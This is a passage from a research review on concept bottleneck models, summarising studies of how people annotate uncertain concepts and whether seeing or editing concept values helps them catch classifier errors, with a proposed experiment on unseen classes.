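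Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Many easy zeros, such as a 0% probability that a bird is purple, also improve the average result. People generally gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones. They often left out a plausible option or rounded a strong impression up to 100%. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against the usual features of each species, so some apparent mistakes may be accurate descriptions of an unusual photograph.

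The answers did not always help the models. Even when Collins and colleagues used the true species to pick the most useful concept to ask about next, some human answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training models on uncertain concept labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In Pugnana and colleagues' experiments on CUB, where the simulated answers reflected the annotators' uncertainty, a model that could ask about concepts was no more accurate at identifying species than one that could pass only the label decision to a person.

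Collins and colleagues found that accuracy after corrections could change greatly depending on the number they substituted for "probably" in the original CUB annotations. Whether they spread the doubt over all the options in a group or only a few also made a difference. For example, someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed bill may be certain that it is not rounded.

When a bird's tail is out of view, even an expert cannot tell its shape. An interface that accepts only "present" or "absent" forces the expert to guess, and the safeguard then treats that guess as certain. A "cannot tell" button that leaves the model's probability unchanged would avoid this. For an unseen class, the named options may also not fit. A reviewer describing a leopard's rosettes using only "striped" and "plain" could reasonably choose either. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also caution that a concept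 value may not mean what its name suggests.

### Whether concept values help people notice errors

The best recent evidence comes from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, who ran two studies with 705 participants in total. One group of participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another classified photographs as one of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right. Depending on the condition, people worked alone, saw the model's label, also saw six concepts, or could also change the concepts and watch the label update. Their accuracy was:

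| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study. But of the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts but could not change them classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Concepts can therefore help people resist a wrong answer. There was no significant difference of this kind for the sparrows.

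When a displayed concept value differed from the annotation, participants changed it only 22% of the time for emails and 33% of the time for sparrows. They also changed 9% and 5% of the correct values, respectively. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label only, but these participants may have been more motivated. A system that relies on reviewers to spot a false "has stripes" should not assume that they will check it without a prompt.

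Experts may not behave very differently. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease to diagnose ten images each using a CBM. The seven who changed concept values were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the other five, a difference far too small to be meaningful in such a group. On images where nobody changed a concept, the experts agreed with the model 82% of the time, although the model was right on only 70% of the images. Where they did change concepts, they agreed with its initial label 66% of the time. Changing concepts may have made them more sceptical, or they may have changed concepts because they already had doubts.

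Furby and colleagues also asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play the card game blackjack with advice from a CBM. Half used a weaker model, which had learned aces and sevens in a different style from the one in the game. The model knew these cards but not their style in the game, which is perhaps the closest any of these studies comes to unfamiliar inputs. Among people who used the weaker model without heat maps of the image, those who corrected concepts chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have but did not. Across all groups, however, corrections brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

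*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested people on out-of-distribution cases in three tasks. Interactive explanations made the AI's help seem more useful but improved decisions little, and may have reinforced people's existing biases. The explanations were not specific to CBMs, and the study examined shifts in the data rather than unseen classes.

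No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether concept values help people catch inputs from unseen classes. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, every item belonged to one of two classes, and participants could not answer "neither". A suitable experiment could keep their four conditions, add a few photographs of a third sparrow species and let participants answer "neither". It would need to count false alarms as well as catches. It would also need to keep the third species rare, because people who expect an unfamiliar species in half the photographs will probably look harder than a reviewer who sees one in a hundred.
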